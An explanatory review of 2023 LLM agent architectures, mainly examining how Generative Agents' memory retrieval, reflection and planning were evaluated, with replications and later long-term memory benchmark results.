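# Generative Agents, CAMEL, Reflexion and Voyager: what these LLM agent architectures showed and what they left unmeasured

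## What a language-model agent was in early 2023

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to produce a likely continuation of a text, which may be an answer, a plan or a computer program. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop. A program treats part of the model's output as an action, carries it out in a game, on a website or on a computer, and feeds the result back to the model as text. The prompts, memory and control code around the model make up the agent architecture.

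Between March and May 2023, four groups of researchers released architectures of this kind. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) gave the inhabitants of a simulated town memory, reflection and planning. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) assigned roles to two chatbots and had them work through a shared task. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write notes on its failed attempts and gave it those notes before the next try. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) played the video game Minecraft, writing its own skills as programs and storing them. Each addition is easiest to understand in light of what the models and the plain loop could not do at the time.

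### The models

An LLM reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The text supplied at the start is the prompt. OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) showed that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), could take on new tasks from instructions and a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. A developer can therefore build an agent largely by writing prompts, as all four groups did.

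The sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token; higher values make the output more varied. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that one of their models did best at 0.2 with one try at a programming problem and at 0.8 with a hundred, because varied tries are more likely to include a correct one.

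The context window is the limited amount of text an LLM can read at once. A fact outside the window has no effect on the output unless the model learned it in training. Agents with large stores of text therefore need a way to choose what goes in, and they usually use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can compare two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. "The mug is on the desk" should have a higher similarity to "a cup stands by the laptop" than to "the election is on Tuesday". Generative Agents searches its characters' memories this way, and Voyager uses embeddings to look up stored programs.

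All four papers relied on OpenAI's models. Reflexion used GPT-3 for household tasks and GPT-4 for most of its programming tests. CAMEL paired two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. Generative Agents used the same model for its whole simulated town, because programmers still needed an invitation to use GPT-4. Voyager used GPT-4 to write programs and GPT-3.5, which cost a fifteenth as much, for simpler text work.

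GPT-4 was much stronger than GPT-3.5, but still weak by later standards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 solved three of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, and GPT-3.5 solved none. The report also lists three limits that GPT-4 shared with its predecessors: it stated false things as fact ("hallucination"), had a limited context window, and did not learn from experience. The last limit is important for agents because a model's parameters stay fixed after training, so an agent can draw on earlier events only if its prompt includes a record of them.

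### One run of the loop

Reflexion builds directly on an earlier loop called ReAct, for "reasoning and acting", and Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with it. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from the agent's context, the running record of what it has observed and done:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here each *o* is an observation and each *a* is an action, and the model produces the next action, aₜ, from cₜ. Ordinarily, each action comes from a set A of actions that the environment accepts, such as "open drawer 6". ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. Text from L is called a thought. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context, where later steps can use it. The prompt begins with a few example runs on similar tasks, in which a person has written out the thoughts and actions.

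One of the test environments was ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated homes. Shinn and colleagues print a run in which the task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The first observation lists objects including a bed, two desks, six drawers, six shelves and a safe. In its first thought, the agent plans to find and take a mug, then find and use a lamp. In its second, it guesses where mugs tend to be and decides to start at drawer 1. It then begins to act, and the game returns a line of text after each action. Drawer 1 is closed. Drawer 6 holds a keychain. Desk 1 holds a credit card, a laptop, a pen, a pencil, a mug and a desk lamp, and the agent picks up the mug.

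At that point the agent only has to switch on the lamp in front of it. Instead, it lists places where a lamp might be and plans to search them one by one, starting with desk 1, where it already is. The game reports that nothing happens. Desk 2 holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. There is no lamp among them, but the agent's next thought is that it has found a desk lamp. It tries twice to use the lamp, nothing happens either time, and the attempt fails.

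Nothing inside the loop could detect this mistake. A false thought stays in the context alongside the true observations, and the model continues from both. Shinn and colleagues report that in failed runs the agent often acted for many steps as if it held an object it had never picked up. Yao and colleagues describe another common failure, in which the model gets stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. ALFWorld is little help, since it signals only whether the task is complete. Shinn and colleagues dealt with this partly by adding a hand-written rule outside the model, which counted an attempt as stuck if the same action drew the same response for more than three cycles or if the agent had taken more than 30 actions.

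Trying again does not help much either. When the game resets, the context goes back to only the instructions and worked examples, and the model's parameters are unchanged. Shinn and colleagues gave a plain ReAct agent repeated tries at 134 ALFWorld tasks, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh tries.

In 2023, an agent's full history could not all be kept in the prompt because there was no room. Park and colleagues write that a character's full record did not fit in the context window and could also distract the model. Reflexion usually keeps between one and three notes, also because space is limited. Li and colleagues capped their chatbots' conversations at 40 messages to save money, since the model processes all the earlier messages again with each new one, and the cost therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. If messages are equally long, the model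 processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages over a conversation of 20, and 820 over a conversation of 40.

### Baselines, ablations and pass@1

To find out whether an added component helps, researchers compare the new system with a simpler one, called a baseline. They can also run an ablation, which removes one component to see how much it contributes.

Yao and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment has both. One baseline was BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, whose best version solved 37% of the 134 test games. For the ablation, the researchers deleted the thoughts from ReAct's worked examples and left the actions in place. The best agent without thoughts solved 45% of the games; the best with thoughts solved 71%. (The model here was Google's PaLM. With GPT-3, ReAct reached 78.4%.)

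The ablation shows that removing the thoughts hurt performance, but not why they had helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts further and found that performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not on mixing thoughts with actions or on the particular content of the thoughts. Changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt the agent's performance. The 26-point gap still stands as a measurement, but Yao and colleagues' explanation for it is in doubt.

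The standard measure for programming is pass@1, the share of problems a system solves when it submits one program for each. Chen and colleagues introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short hand-written problems, each with a few automatic tests. An easy one is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. If 82 of a system's 164 programs pass all their tests, its pass@1 is 50%.

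The more general measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of *k* programs passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating *n* programs for a problem, counting the *c* that pass, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*; the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Suppose 3 programs out of 10 pass. Then pass@1 is 0.3, but pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The effect on real scores is just as large. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

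A pass@100 score assumes that someone who can run the real tests picks a program that passes from the 100 attempts. An agent that revises its program after seeing the results of those tests also relies on them, and it has had several tries even if it submits only one program. Shinn and colleagues make this point about earlier debugging systems, which in their view could not report pass@1.

### The four papers

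Three of the four additions address weaknesses of the plain loop. Generative Agents deals with a history too long for the context window, Reflexion with lessons lost between attempts, and Voyager with the loss of working solutions. CAMEL instead addresses chat models' dependence on a person to keep supplying the next instruction, and gives that job to a second chatbot.

| Paper | First posted | Institutions | Environment | Added component | Headline claim |
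|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinn and colleagues, *Reflexion* | March 2023 | Northeastern, MIT, Princeton | Household text games, Wikipedia questions, programming problems | Written notes on failed attempts | "91% pass@1 accuracy on the HumanEval coding benchmark", against 80% for GPT-4 |
| Li and colleagues, *CAMEL* | March 2023 | King Abdullah University of Science and Technology | Conversation between two chatbots | Assigned roles and a shared task | Solutions "outperform those generated in a single shot by gpt-3.5-turbo" |
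| Park and colleagues, *Generative Agents* | April 2023 | Stanford, Google Research, Google DeepMind | Smallville, a simulated town of 25 characters | Memory, reflection and planning | Agents "produce believable individual and emergent social behaviors" |
| Wang and colleagues, *Voyager* | May 2023 | NVIDIA, Caltech, UT Austin, Stanford, UW Madison | Minecraft | A library of programs the agent has written | 3.3 times more unique items, 2.3 times longer distances and key milestones "up to 15.3× faster" than earlier systems |

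These claims are about very different things, and no single score could rank them. The same five questions apply to each, though.

An agent's success could be judged by a set of tests, a game, a human rater or another LLM, and some of these are much easier to satisfy than others. A new agent may also beat a single answer from the same model simply because it made more attempts, so it is more informative to use a compute-matched comparison, in which both sides get equal tokens, attempts or dollars.

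An agent's score is easier to interpret when we know how many runs were made, how much money they cost and how many calls to the model they used. Yao and colleagues tried six selections of worked examples for each type of ALFWorld task. The best result was 71% and the average was 57%, so the choice of examples alone changed the score substantially.

Yao and colleagues warned that an LLM connected to the web or to physical surroundings could look up private information or take harmful actions, so they limited their own agent to Wikipedia and a mock shop where it could not make real purchases. This was a sensible precaution, but an experiment in which the agent can do no damage gives little information about how it would act in a setting where it could.

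## Generative Agents: memory, reflection and planning in a simulated town

Park and colleagues wanted to create characters whose behaviour would stay believable over several days. A believable character gives an illusion of life, like a figure in an animated film, and is judged by how convincing people find it. It may still act differently from a real person in the same position. The researchers write that an agent does something or goes somewhere as shorthand, and do not attribute humanlike agency to the software.

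Their town, Smallville, resembles the computer game The Sims and has houses, a college dormitory, a café, a bar, shops and a park. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each of its 25 characters. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind. The software splits the paragraph at the semicolons and stores each piece as one of John's first memories.

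The software translates between the town and the model's text. It stores the town as a tree of buildings, their rooms and the objects in them, and turns parts of the tree into sentences such as "there is a stove in the kitchen". At each time step it gives every agent a description of the people and objects within its visual range. The model then generates a sentence about what the character is doing. For example, when Eddy is about to take a short walk around his workspace, the software prompts the model to choose an area, then a part of that area, until the choice narrows to the garden of the Lin family's house. Ordinary game code then moves him there. The model also updates the state of objects. When Isabella Rodriguez, who runs the café, makes an espresso, the coffee machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee".

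### The memory stream and retrieval

Everything an agent perceives, plans or concludes goes into its memory stream, a record in plain language. Each entry has a description, the time it was created and the time it was last retrieved. Most entries are observations, many of them trivial, such as the refrigerator being empty.

Summarising the full record to fit it into the prompt worked poorly. When the model was given a summary of all Isabella's experiences and asked what she was passionate about, it produced bland remarks about collaborations and a clean café. When it was given a selection of relevant memories instead, it answered with making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party. The architecture therefore uses three scores to select memories for each situation.

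Recency is 0.995^h, where *h* is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. Each retrieval resets *h* to zero, so memories in regular use keep a high recency score. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory is created. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10; the model rated "cleaning up the room" 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation.

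These scores have different ranges, so the software rescales each of them across the agent's memories before adding them up:

rescaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

score = recency + importance + relevance

The general formula weights each term, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The highest-scoring memories go into the prompt until it is full.

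Suppose that Isabella is planning her party and has only three memories. Two hours ago she wiped the counter. Thirty hours ago her friend Maria agreed to help with the decorations. A hundred hours ago a customer asked whether the café ever holds events. With invented but plausible ratings and similarities, the calculation looks like this:

| Memory | 0.995^h | Recency, rescaled | Importance (rescaled) | Similarity (rescaled) | Score |
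|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping the counter, 2 hours ago | 0.990 | 1.00 | 2 (0.00) | 0.70 (0.00) | 1.00 |
| Maria's offer, 30 hours ago | 0.860 | 0.66 | 8 (1.00) | 0.80 (0.50) | 2.16 |
| The customer's question, 100 hours ago | 0.606 | 0.00 | 5 (0.50) | 0.90 (1.00) | 1.50 |

Maria's offer ranks first, although it is neither the newest memory nor the one most similar to the situation. The customer's question ranks second and the counter last.

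Because of the rescaling, a memory's score depends on what else is in the stream. Adding an unrelated memory with a similarity of 0.10 and middling values for age and importance lowers the minimum similarity from 0.70 to 0.10. The counter's rescaled relevance then rises from 0 to 0.75 and its total from 1.00 to 1.75, which puts it above the customer's question, still at 1.50. Rescaling also exaggerates differences in age. Before rescaling, a memory takes about 138 game hours to lose half its recency value, but after rescaling the stalest memory always gets a zero and the freshest a one.

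Park and colleagues suggest that others tune the formula's three parts, and do not present it as the best one. Parts of it are still in use. Mesa-LLM is a library for building simulations with LLM agents, and its *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* credits the paper and uses the same decay factor and rescaling. It counts simulation steps instead of hours, however, and does not yet include relevance.

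### Reflection

An agent that has only observations tends to base its answers on what appears in them most often. In an interview, Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, was asked whom he would choose to spend an hour with. Using observations alone, the model picked Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbour, because the two met most often, although they only ever passed each other. Maria was a better answer because she and Klaus both spent long hours on research, but no single observation contained that fact.

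Reflection adds such conclusions to the memory stream. The software sums the importance ratings of recent events and starts a reflection when the total passes 150. Nineteen events rated 8 would be enough, as would 76 rated 2. In practice, the agents reflected two or three times a day.

Reflection starts with the agent's 100 most recent memories. The software asks the model for the three most salient high-level questions that could be answered from these memories, and gets questions such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. It uses each question as a search query to retrieve relevant memories, which may include earlier reflections. It then numbers the retrieved memories and asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the memories that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The software saves the insight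 as a new memory, with pointers to those four memories.

Reflections can draw on other reflections, so they form trees, with observations at the bottom and more abstract statements about a character above them. A researcher can follow a reflection's pointers back to the memories it cites, but those memories may not support it, because the same model writes the reflection and chooses the citations.

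### Plans, reactions and conversation

If the model generates each action separately, it produces whatever is plausible at that moment. The agent Klaus then eats lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch is reasonable at each of those times. A plan prevents this by fixing a sequence of activities in advance, each with a place, a starting time and a duration.

Planning works from the top down. The software gives the model a summary of the character and of the previous day, and the model divides the new day into five to eight parts. Eddy, a music student, plans to go to classes at 10:00, work on his composition from 1:00 to 5:00 and have dinner at 5:30. The model then splits the afternoon into hours, and each hour into actions of 5 to 15 minutes: at 4:00 he has a snack, at 4:05 he takes a short walk, and at 4:50 he tidies his workspace. The software adds this detail only for the near future,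 since the plan will probably change. It also stores plans in the memory stream, where it can retrieve them alongside observations and reflections.

An agent can depart from its plan at any time step in response to new observations. One afternoon, John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The software searches John's memory for his relationship with Eddy and what Eddy is doing, and summarises the results: Eddy is his son, has been working on a composition, and likes to walk while he thinks about music. It then prompts the model for whether and how John should react. The output is a suggestion that John ask about the composition, and the software rewrites his plan from that moment on.

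The conversation uses the same parts. The software generates John's opening line from his summarised memories of Eddy and his reason for speaking. This line is a new event for Eddy, so the software retrieves his memories of John and generates a reply from those and the dialogue so far. The two take turns until one ends the conversation. Both then have a memory of it, which is how news spreads in Smallville.

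### The interview study

Park and colleagues tested the architecture by interviewing the agents at the end of a two-day simulation. They asked 25 questions in five categories: self-knowledge ("Give an introduction of yourself"), memory ("Who is running for mayor?"), plans ("What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?"), reactions ("Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?") and reflections, such as the question about whom to spend time with.

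The evaluation compared five sets of answers: one from the full system, three from versions that could read less of the memory stream, and one written by people. For each of the 25 characters, a crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks online) watched a replay of the character's two days, inspected its memories and answered in its voice. The first author checked one answer from each worker for coherence and style, and had other workers redo the answers for four characters.

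The judges were 100 other people, recruited online in the United States and paid $15 an hour. Each watched a replay of one randomly chosen character, with access to its memories, saw one question from each category, and ranked the five sources from most to least believable. The researchers turned the ranks into ratings with TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating Xbox players. Like a chess rating, a TrueSkill rating goes up when a player beats others, but it can also handle contests with more than two players.

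| Source of the answers | Rating (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Estimated share of comparisons the full system wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| No access to the memory stream | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

Park and colleagues report only the ratings and uncertainties. They summarise the gap between the full system and the version without memory as an effect size of d = 8.16, "or eight standard deviations". That would be an enormous effect. By comparison, the heights of adult men and women differ by roughly two standard deviations.

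The number is misleading because of what it divides by. Cohen's d is normally the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, so it tells a reader how much two groups overlap. In TrueSkill, as Microsoft explains, σ is the spread of the system's belief about a player's skill. It measures how precisely the data have pinned down a rating, and more data make it smaller. If the skills are fixed, four times as many judges would roughly halve σ and so double d, even if every new judge had the same preferences as the old ones. (The printed figures don't give 8.16 in any case. The difference is 8.68, and dividing it by a pooled σ of 0.71 gives 12.2.)

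The percentages in the last column are easier to interpret. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, assume that a player's performance varies around their skill from one contest to the next, with a standard deviation β. The documentation for the TrueSkill software package gives the resulting chance that A beats B, which for two single players is

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )

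where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By default, ratings start at 25 and β is 25/6, or about 4.17. The percentages assume that Park and colleagues kept these defaults. The five ratings average 25.3, which fits. For the full system against the version without reflections, the difference of 3.01 divided by 5.98 is 0.50, and Φ(0.50) is about 69%. Measured against β, the gap between the full system and the version without memory is about 2.1 standard deviations. It is still a large effect, but a judge would prefer the memoryless answers about one time in fourteen.

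The test itself produced part of that gap. The judges had just watched the character's life and could read its memories, while a version without memories could not know who was running for mayor. Abigail Chen, an animator, denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv Patel when she had no access to her memories, but described him in detail when she did. The comparison confirms that the retrieval system delivers usable facts, but it is weaker evidence of how lifelike the characters are in other ways.

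The evidence for reflection is more interesting because the version without it could still look up all its observations and plans. Without reflections, Maria did not know what Wolfgang liked when asked what she might give him for his birthday, despite many conversations with him. With reflections, she suggested books or software for composing music because he was interested in mathematical music composition. The preference of about 69% for the version with reflection is a real but moderate gain.

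Planning has the weakest support. Removing plans from the version that already lacked reflections lowered its rating by 1.24 points, equivalent to losing about 58% of comparisons. The paper reports this difference as significant (p < 0.001), yet it reports no significant difference between the crowdworkers and the memoryless version, whose ratings are further apart. No version lacked only plans, so their value alongside reflections is unknown. The statistical test, Kruskal–Wallis, is also meant for independent groups, but each judge ranked all five sources. This matters little for the biggest gaps but more for one this small. Interviews are also a poor way to test planning, because it was meant to prevent behavior such as a character eating lunch three times, and the judges ranked only answers.

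Park and colleagues argue that their ablations were conservative because all the versions answered from memories that the full system had collected. They reason that an agent without reflections and plans would have spent the two days differently, presumably less coherently, and done worse in the interview. They chose not to run separate simulations because these would have diverged and been hard to compare. Their reasoning is plausible, but only those simulations could confirm it, and it has no bearing on the comparison with crowdworkers.

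Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) repeated that comparison, reporting that the judges found the agents more believable than humans pretending to be the agents. This is accurate, but it matters that the humans were pretending. The workers had to imitate an invented character from a replay and a long list of notes, while the software could search the same notes in full. Park and colleagues describe the workers as a check on basic competence, not as the best that people could do.

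### Two days in Smallville

The other evaluation followed all 25 agents as they interacted for two game days. At the start, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café. At the end, Park and colleagues asked every agent about both. Eight knew of Sam's candidacy and 13 knew of the party, counting Sam and Isabella. The researchers checked the agents' memory streams and found the conversation in which each had heard the news.

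They also asked each agent whether it knew of each of the others. They counted two agents as having a relationship if both said yes, and calculated the network density, the share of possible pairs that were connected:

density = 2E / (V(V − 1))

The 25 agents form 300 possible pairs. Network density, the share of those pairs that were connected, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from 50 pairs to 222. "Relationship" overstates what this measured, since two characters who had exchanged a few sentences in the park would count. Of 453 answers about knowing other agents, six (1.3%) were hallucinated.

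The party depended on a longer chain of events. Isabella invited friends and customers, and her job helped because customers came to her. She spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating the café and got Maria to help. Maria invited Klaus. At five o'clock on Valentine's Day, five of the 12 agents who had heard about the party turned up. The researchers had supplied Isabella's intention to hold the party and Maria's crush on Klaus, and the agents generated the invitations, the decorating and the arrivals during the simulation.

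Of the seven who stayed away, three cited conflicting commitments; Rajiv, a painter, was too busy with an upcoming show. The other four told the researchers they were interested in the party but had made no plan to go that day. Their interview answers would have suggested that they were coming, so the attendance figure, though small, is better evidence about behaviour than the interview ratings.

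### Where the characters went wrong

Agents sometimes failed to retrieve all the relevant memories, which left odd gaps in their answers. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy but replied that he had not been following the election closely. Tom Moreno wasn't sure whether there was a party, but remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at it. The software had retrieved his memory of agreeing to that discussion but not his memory of hearing about the party. Retrieval became harder as agents accumulated memories, and the added memories also changed where they chose to go. Many agents first chose the café for lunch, then learned about a nearby bar and started going there at midday.

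Park and colleagues found few wholly invented memories, but the agents embellished real ones. Isabella knew that Sam was running for office and added that he would make an announcement the next day, although the two had never discussed one. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the model's training data, since the 18th-century economist who wrote the book had the same name.

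Other mistakes came from unstated conventions. Some agents walked into an occupied dormitory bathroom because "dorm bathroom" suggested a room for several people, and a few entered shops after closing time. The researchers thought better descriptions, such as "one-person bathroom", would fix this.

The characters were also too polite and agreeable. Mei opened conversations with her husband with a formal greeting and ended them by telling him it had been good talking to him. Other agents suggested that Isabella turn her party into a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and she rarely refused, although neither suited her character. Over time she adopted their interests and said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is instruction tuning, the additional training that makes a chat model follow requests. If they are right, a town of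 such agents would show more cooperation and less conflict than a town of people, and its characters would become more alike the longer they talked. It is also hard to draw conclusions about the town's social life from a party turnout of five when most of the guests are inclined to say yes.

### One simulation of one town

All the figures from the two days come from a single run with a single model. The 25 agents talked to and influenced each other, so they can't be treated as independent observations. If Isabella had met two fewer talkative customers, several agents who got the news indirectly might never have heard about the party.

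*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) studied groups of eight copies of one model that differed only in a short private briefing. Some groups discussed a budget for 30 rounds, and the copies filled in an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. In both scenarios tested, the answers of copies that had talked shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that hadn't. Copies that wrote to themselves for the same number of steps shifted nearly as much, so a good part of the change may come from accumulating text rather than from interaction. Whatever the cause, agents that share a history are not separate samples. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population counts as one observation, which would give the Smallville results a sample size of one.

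*Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated parts of the run, simulating the same town three times with GPT-4.1-mini. Shortly before the party, 13, 12 and 13 agents knew about it, and eight, six and eight visited the café during it. Five agents, including Klaus and Maria, came every time. The original result therefore appears repeatable, especially the figure of 13 agents who knew about the party.

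However, Choi and colleagues changed the software as well as the model, so this isn't a clean replication. They found that without a strict output format, the model often made mistakes that sent agents to a hard-coded fallback, such as visiting the park. The original yes-or-no decision about starting a conversation was very sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so they replaced it with a probability. They also found that the original interview code, which retrieved a limited set of memories and summarised them, often left out critical information. They gave the model up to 1,000 unsummarised memories instead. Some of the memory failures in 2023 may therefore have come from the interview procedure rather than from what the agent had stored.

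Choi and colleagues ran the town again to study disease. In three matching simulations, the agents read an article about swine flu on the evening before the party. Isabella postponed the party in two of them, and attendance at the café was only one, two and one. In a single simulation with an article about diabetes, attendance stayed at seven, so the agents evidently distinguished infectious from non-infectious disease. But the prompt after the flu article included an instruction to explain how the news might affect the character's social interactions, and a statement that some neighbours had seemed unwell. The prompt in the simulations without news included neither, so some of the effect may come from the wording.

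The spread of the news also depends on who knows whom. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reduced the party to a simple network of 25 agents, with probabilities of passing on the invitation and of attending taken from a DeepSeek model's decisions. With about six acquaintances each, an average of 11.4 agents heard about the party and 4.5 came, close to the 13 and five in the original simulation. With four acquaintances each, about seven heard, and with ten, about 19. When every informed agent could talk to everyone, all 25 heard. The network densities that Park and colleagues report work out to four acquaintances per agent at the start and nearly 18 at the end, so no fixed number describes Smallville. The match with the original 13 is encouraging, but a different and equally reasonable network would not have produced it.

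Park and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They called the timescale short and the crowdworkers an insufficient standard of comparison, and recommended longer simulations with other models and settings. They warned that agents may inherit the underlying model's biases and be less believable as members of marginalised groups, on whom there is less training data. They also said that the agents' robustness was largely unknown, including whether a crafted conversation could convince an agent of an event that never happened. They did not do more partly because simulating two game days took several days and cost thousands of dollars. Even ten repetitions would have been a serious expense in 2023.

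More runs would still not show that the town behaves like a real one. Park told Stanford HAI his hypothesis that if individual agents are believable, "collectively they should also behave like humans". The love of literature that Isabella picked up from other agents counts against it. Larooij and Törnberg's review of the field, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2026), focuses on checking simulations against real behaviour. This was impossible in Smallville because the researchers had invented all 25 characters, so there was no real Isabella whose guest list they could compare with the agent's. Park and other researchers later built agents from interviews with real people, whose answers could be compared with those of the agents.

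## Later tests of long-term memory and of simulated people

Smallville ran for only two days, yet some of its characters lost track of a party. An assistant that works with someone for a year has to find facts in a much longer record, including facts that have changed during that time. Researchers usually test this ability by giving a system a long history and then asking it questions.

### How a memory benchmark works

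Researchers still report scores on two older benchmarks. LoCoMo (2024) has ten long dialogues, each split into many sessions, and 1,986 questions about them. LongMemEval (2025) has 500 questions, each with a history of chats between a user and an assistant. Some are about a fact that the user later changed. Others can't be answered from the history, and the assistant should say so. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) counted an average of about 16,000 tokens per history in LoCoMo and 102,000 in LongMemEval. Current models can read a history of either length in a single prompt.

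*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests memory using recordings of LLM agents doing tasks on customised websites, including an online shop, a forum and ServiceNow, which companies use for IT requests. People wrote 451 questions from the recordings about things an experienced colleague would know, such as where a setting is, which steps a job takes and which problems keep coming back. The researchers made sure that at least two of four leading models got each question wrong without the recordings. Most answers depend on one or two recordings, which the researchers placed in a set of 100 (25 million tokens) or about 500 (115 million).

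The memory system takes in the recordings one by one, receives a question and returns up to 200,000 tokens of material. A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers from that material alone. Software compares short answers with an answer key, and an LLM grades the longer ones. All the memory systems use the same answering model, so a higher score means the system found better material.

Without any material from the recordings, the answering model got 1.3% of questions right. An embedding search for similar slices of the recordings raised this to 42.8% on the small set and 38.1% on the large one. The best system, which saved the recordings as files and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex search them as a programmer would search a codebase, scored 74.9% and 70.1%. It took around two minutes per question, compared with a tenth of a second for the embedding search. The best retrieval system scored 58.6%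 and 57.0%, but it planned its searches with Qwen3.5-9B while Codex used GPT-5.4-mini, so the difference in models may explain some of the gap.

### Retrieval against the full history

When a history fits in the context window, a developer can skip retrieval and put everything in the prompt. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared this with Mem0, a memory system in which an LLM extracts short facts from the conversation and the software later looks up the 20 most similar to the question. GPT-5-mini, which wrote the answers in both cases, scored 92.9% on LoCoMo with the full history and 57.7% with Mem0. On LongMemEval, extraction reduced each history from about 101,600 tokens to 2,900 and dropped some of the answers.

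This doesn't mean that the full history always wins. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, also tried plain retrieval, which cuts the original text into chunks and searches those, with no extraction or summaries. They compared it with 11 dedicated memory systems. Another test, in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), introduced a memory system called StateMem. The LongMemEval scores, in percent, were:

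| Source and answering model | Full history | Plain retrieval | Best memory system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, GPT-5-mini | 82.4 | – | 49.0 (Mem0) |
| *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6 | – | 65.6 (StateMem) |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6 | 72.2 | 71.0 (Mem-T) |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | 68.4 | 81.4 | 79.4 (A-Mem) |
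| He and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 (A-Mem, SimpleMem) |

Plain retrieval with two rounds of search beat all 11 memory systems on all three models. It also beat using the full history, though the evidence is weaker for GPT-5.6 Luna, which answered only 100 questions. With one round of search, retrieval on Luna scored 82%, slightly below using the full history.

He and colleagues traced individual facts to find out why the memory systems lost. One system, PlugMem, kept about 80% of the sampled facts intact. Others were still stored but were harder to find, because the system had split them across entries or reworded them so that they no longer resembled the question. Searching the original text as well as the memories raised SimpleMem's score from 73.6% to 82.8% with Qwen3.6-27B. Smallville's memory stream sensibly stored reflections alongside the original observations instead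 of replacing them.

The results are less clear-cut on harder questions. On MINT-Eval, which requires a system to combine facts and ignore similar but irrelevant ones, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 39.7% with the full history, 38.4% with the best memory system and 34.5% with plain retrieval, all too low for an assistant that people rely on.

LLM systems are particularly weak at handling facts that change. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) gave systems numbered facts, some of which contradicted earlier ones, and told them that the higher number was the newer fact. Some questions required combining several facts, such as where the spouse of a certain person died. With 262,000 tokens of facts, no system got more than 28% of these questions right. The task was manageable with fewer facts, as OpenAI's o4-mini got 80% right with 6,000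 tokens, but its score fell to 14% with 32,000. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

Hu and colleagues also concluded that retrieval is better for finding a passage and a long context is better for understanding a whole text. The advantage of retrieval for finding a passage depends on the model. Their main comparison used GPT-4o-mini, whose 128,000-token window was too small for the histories, so the model did not see the earliest text. GPT-4.1-mini could hold the full histories. On questions about the order of events in novels, it scored 82.6% with the full text and 76.4% with keyword search, but on single facts that had changed, it scored 36% with the full text and 51% with keyword search.

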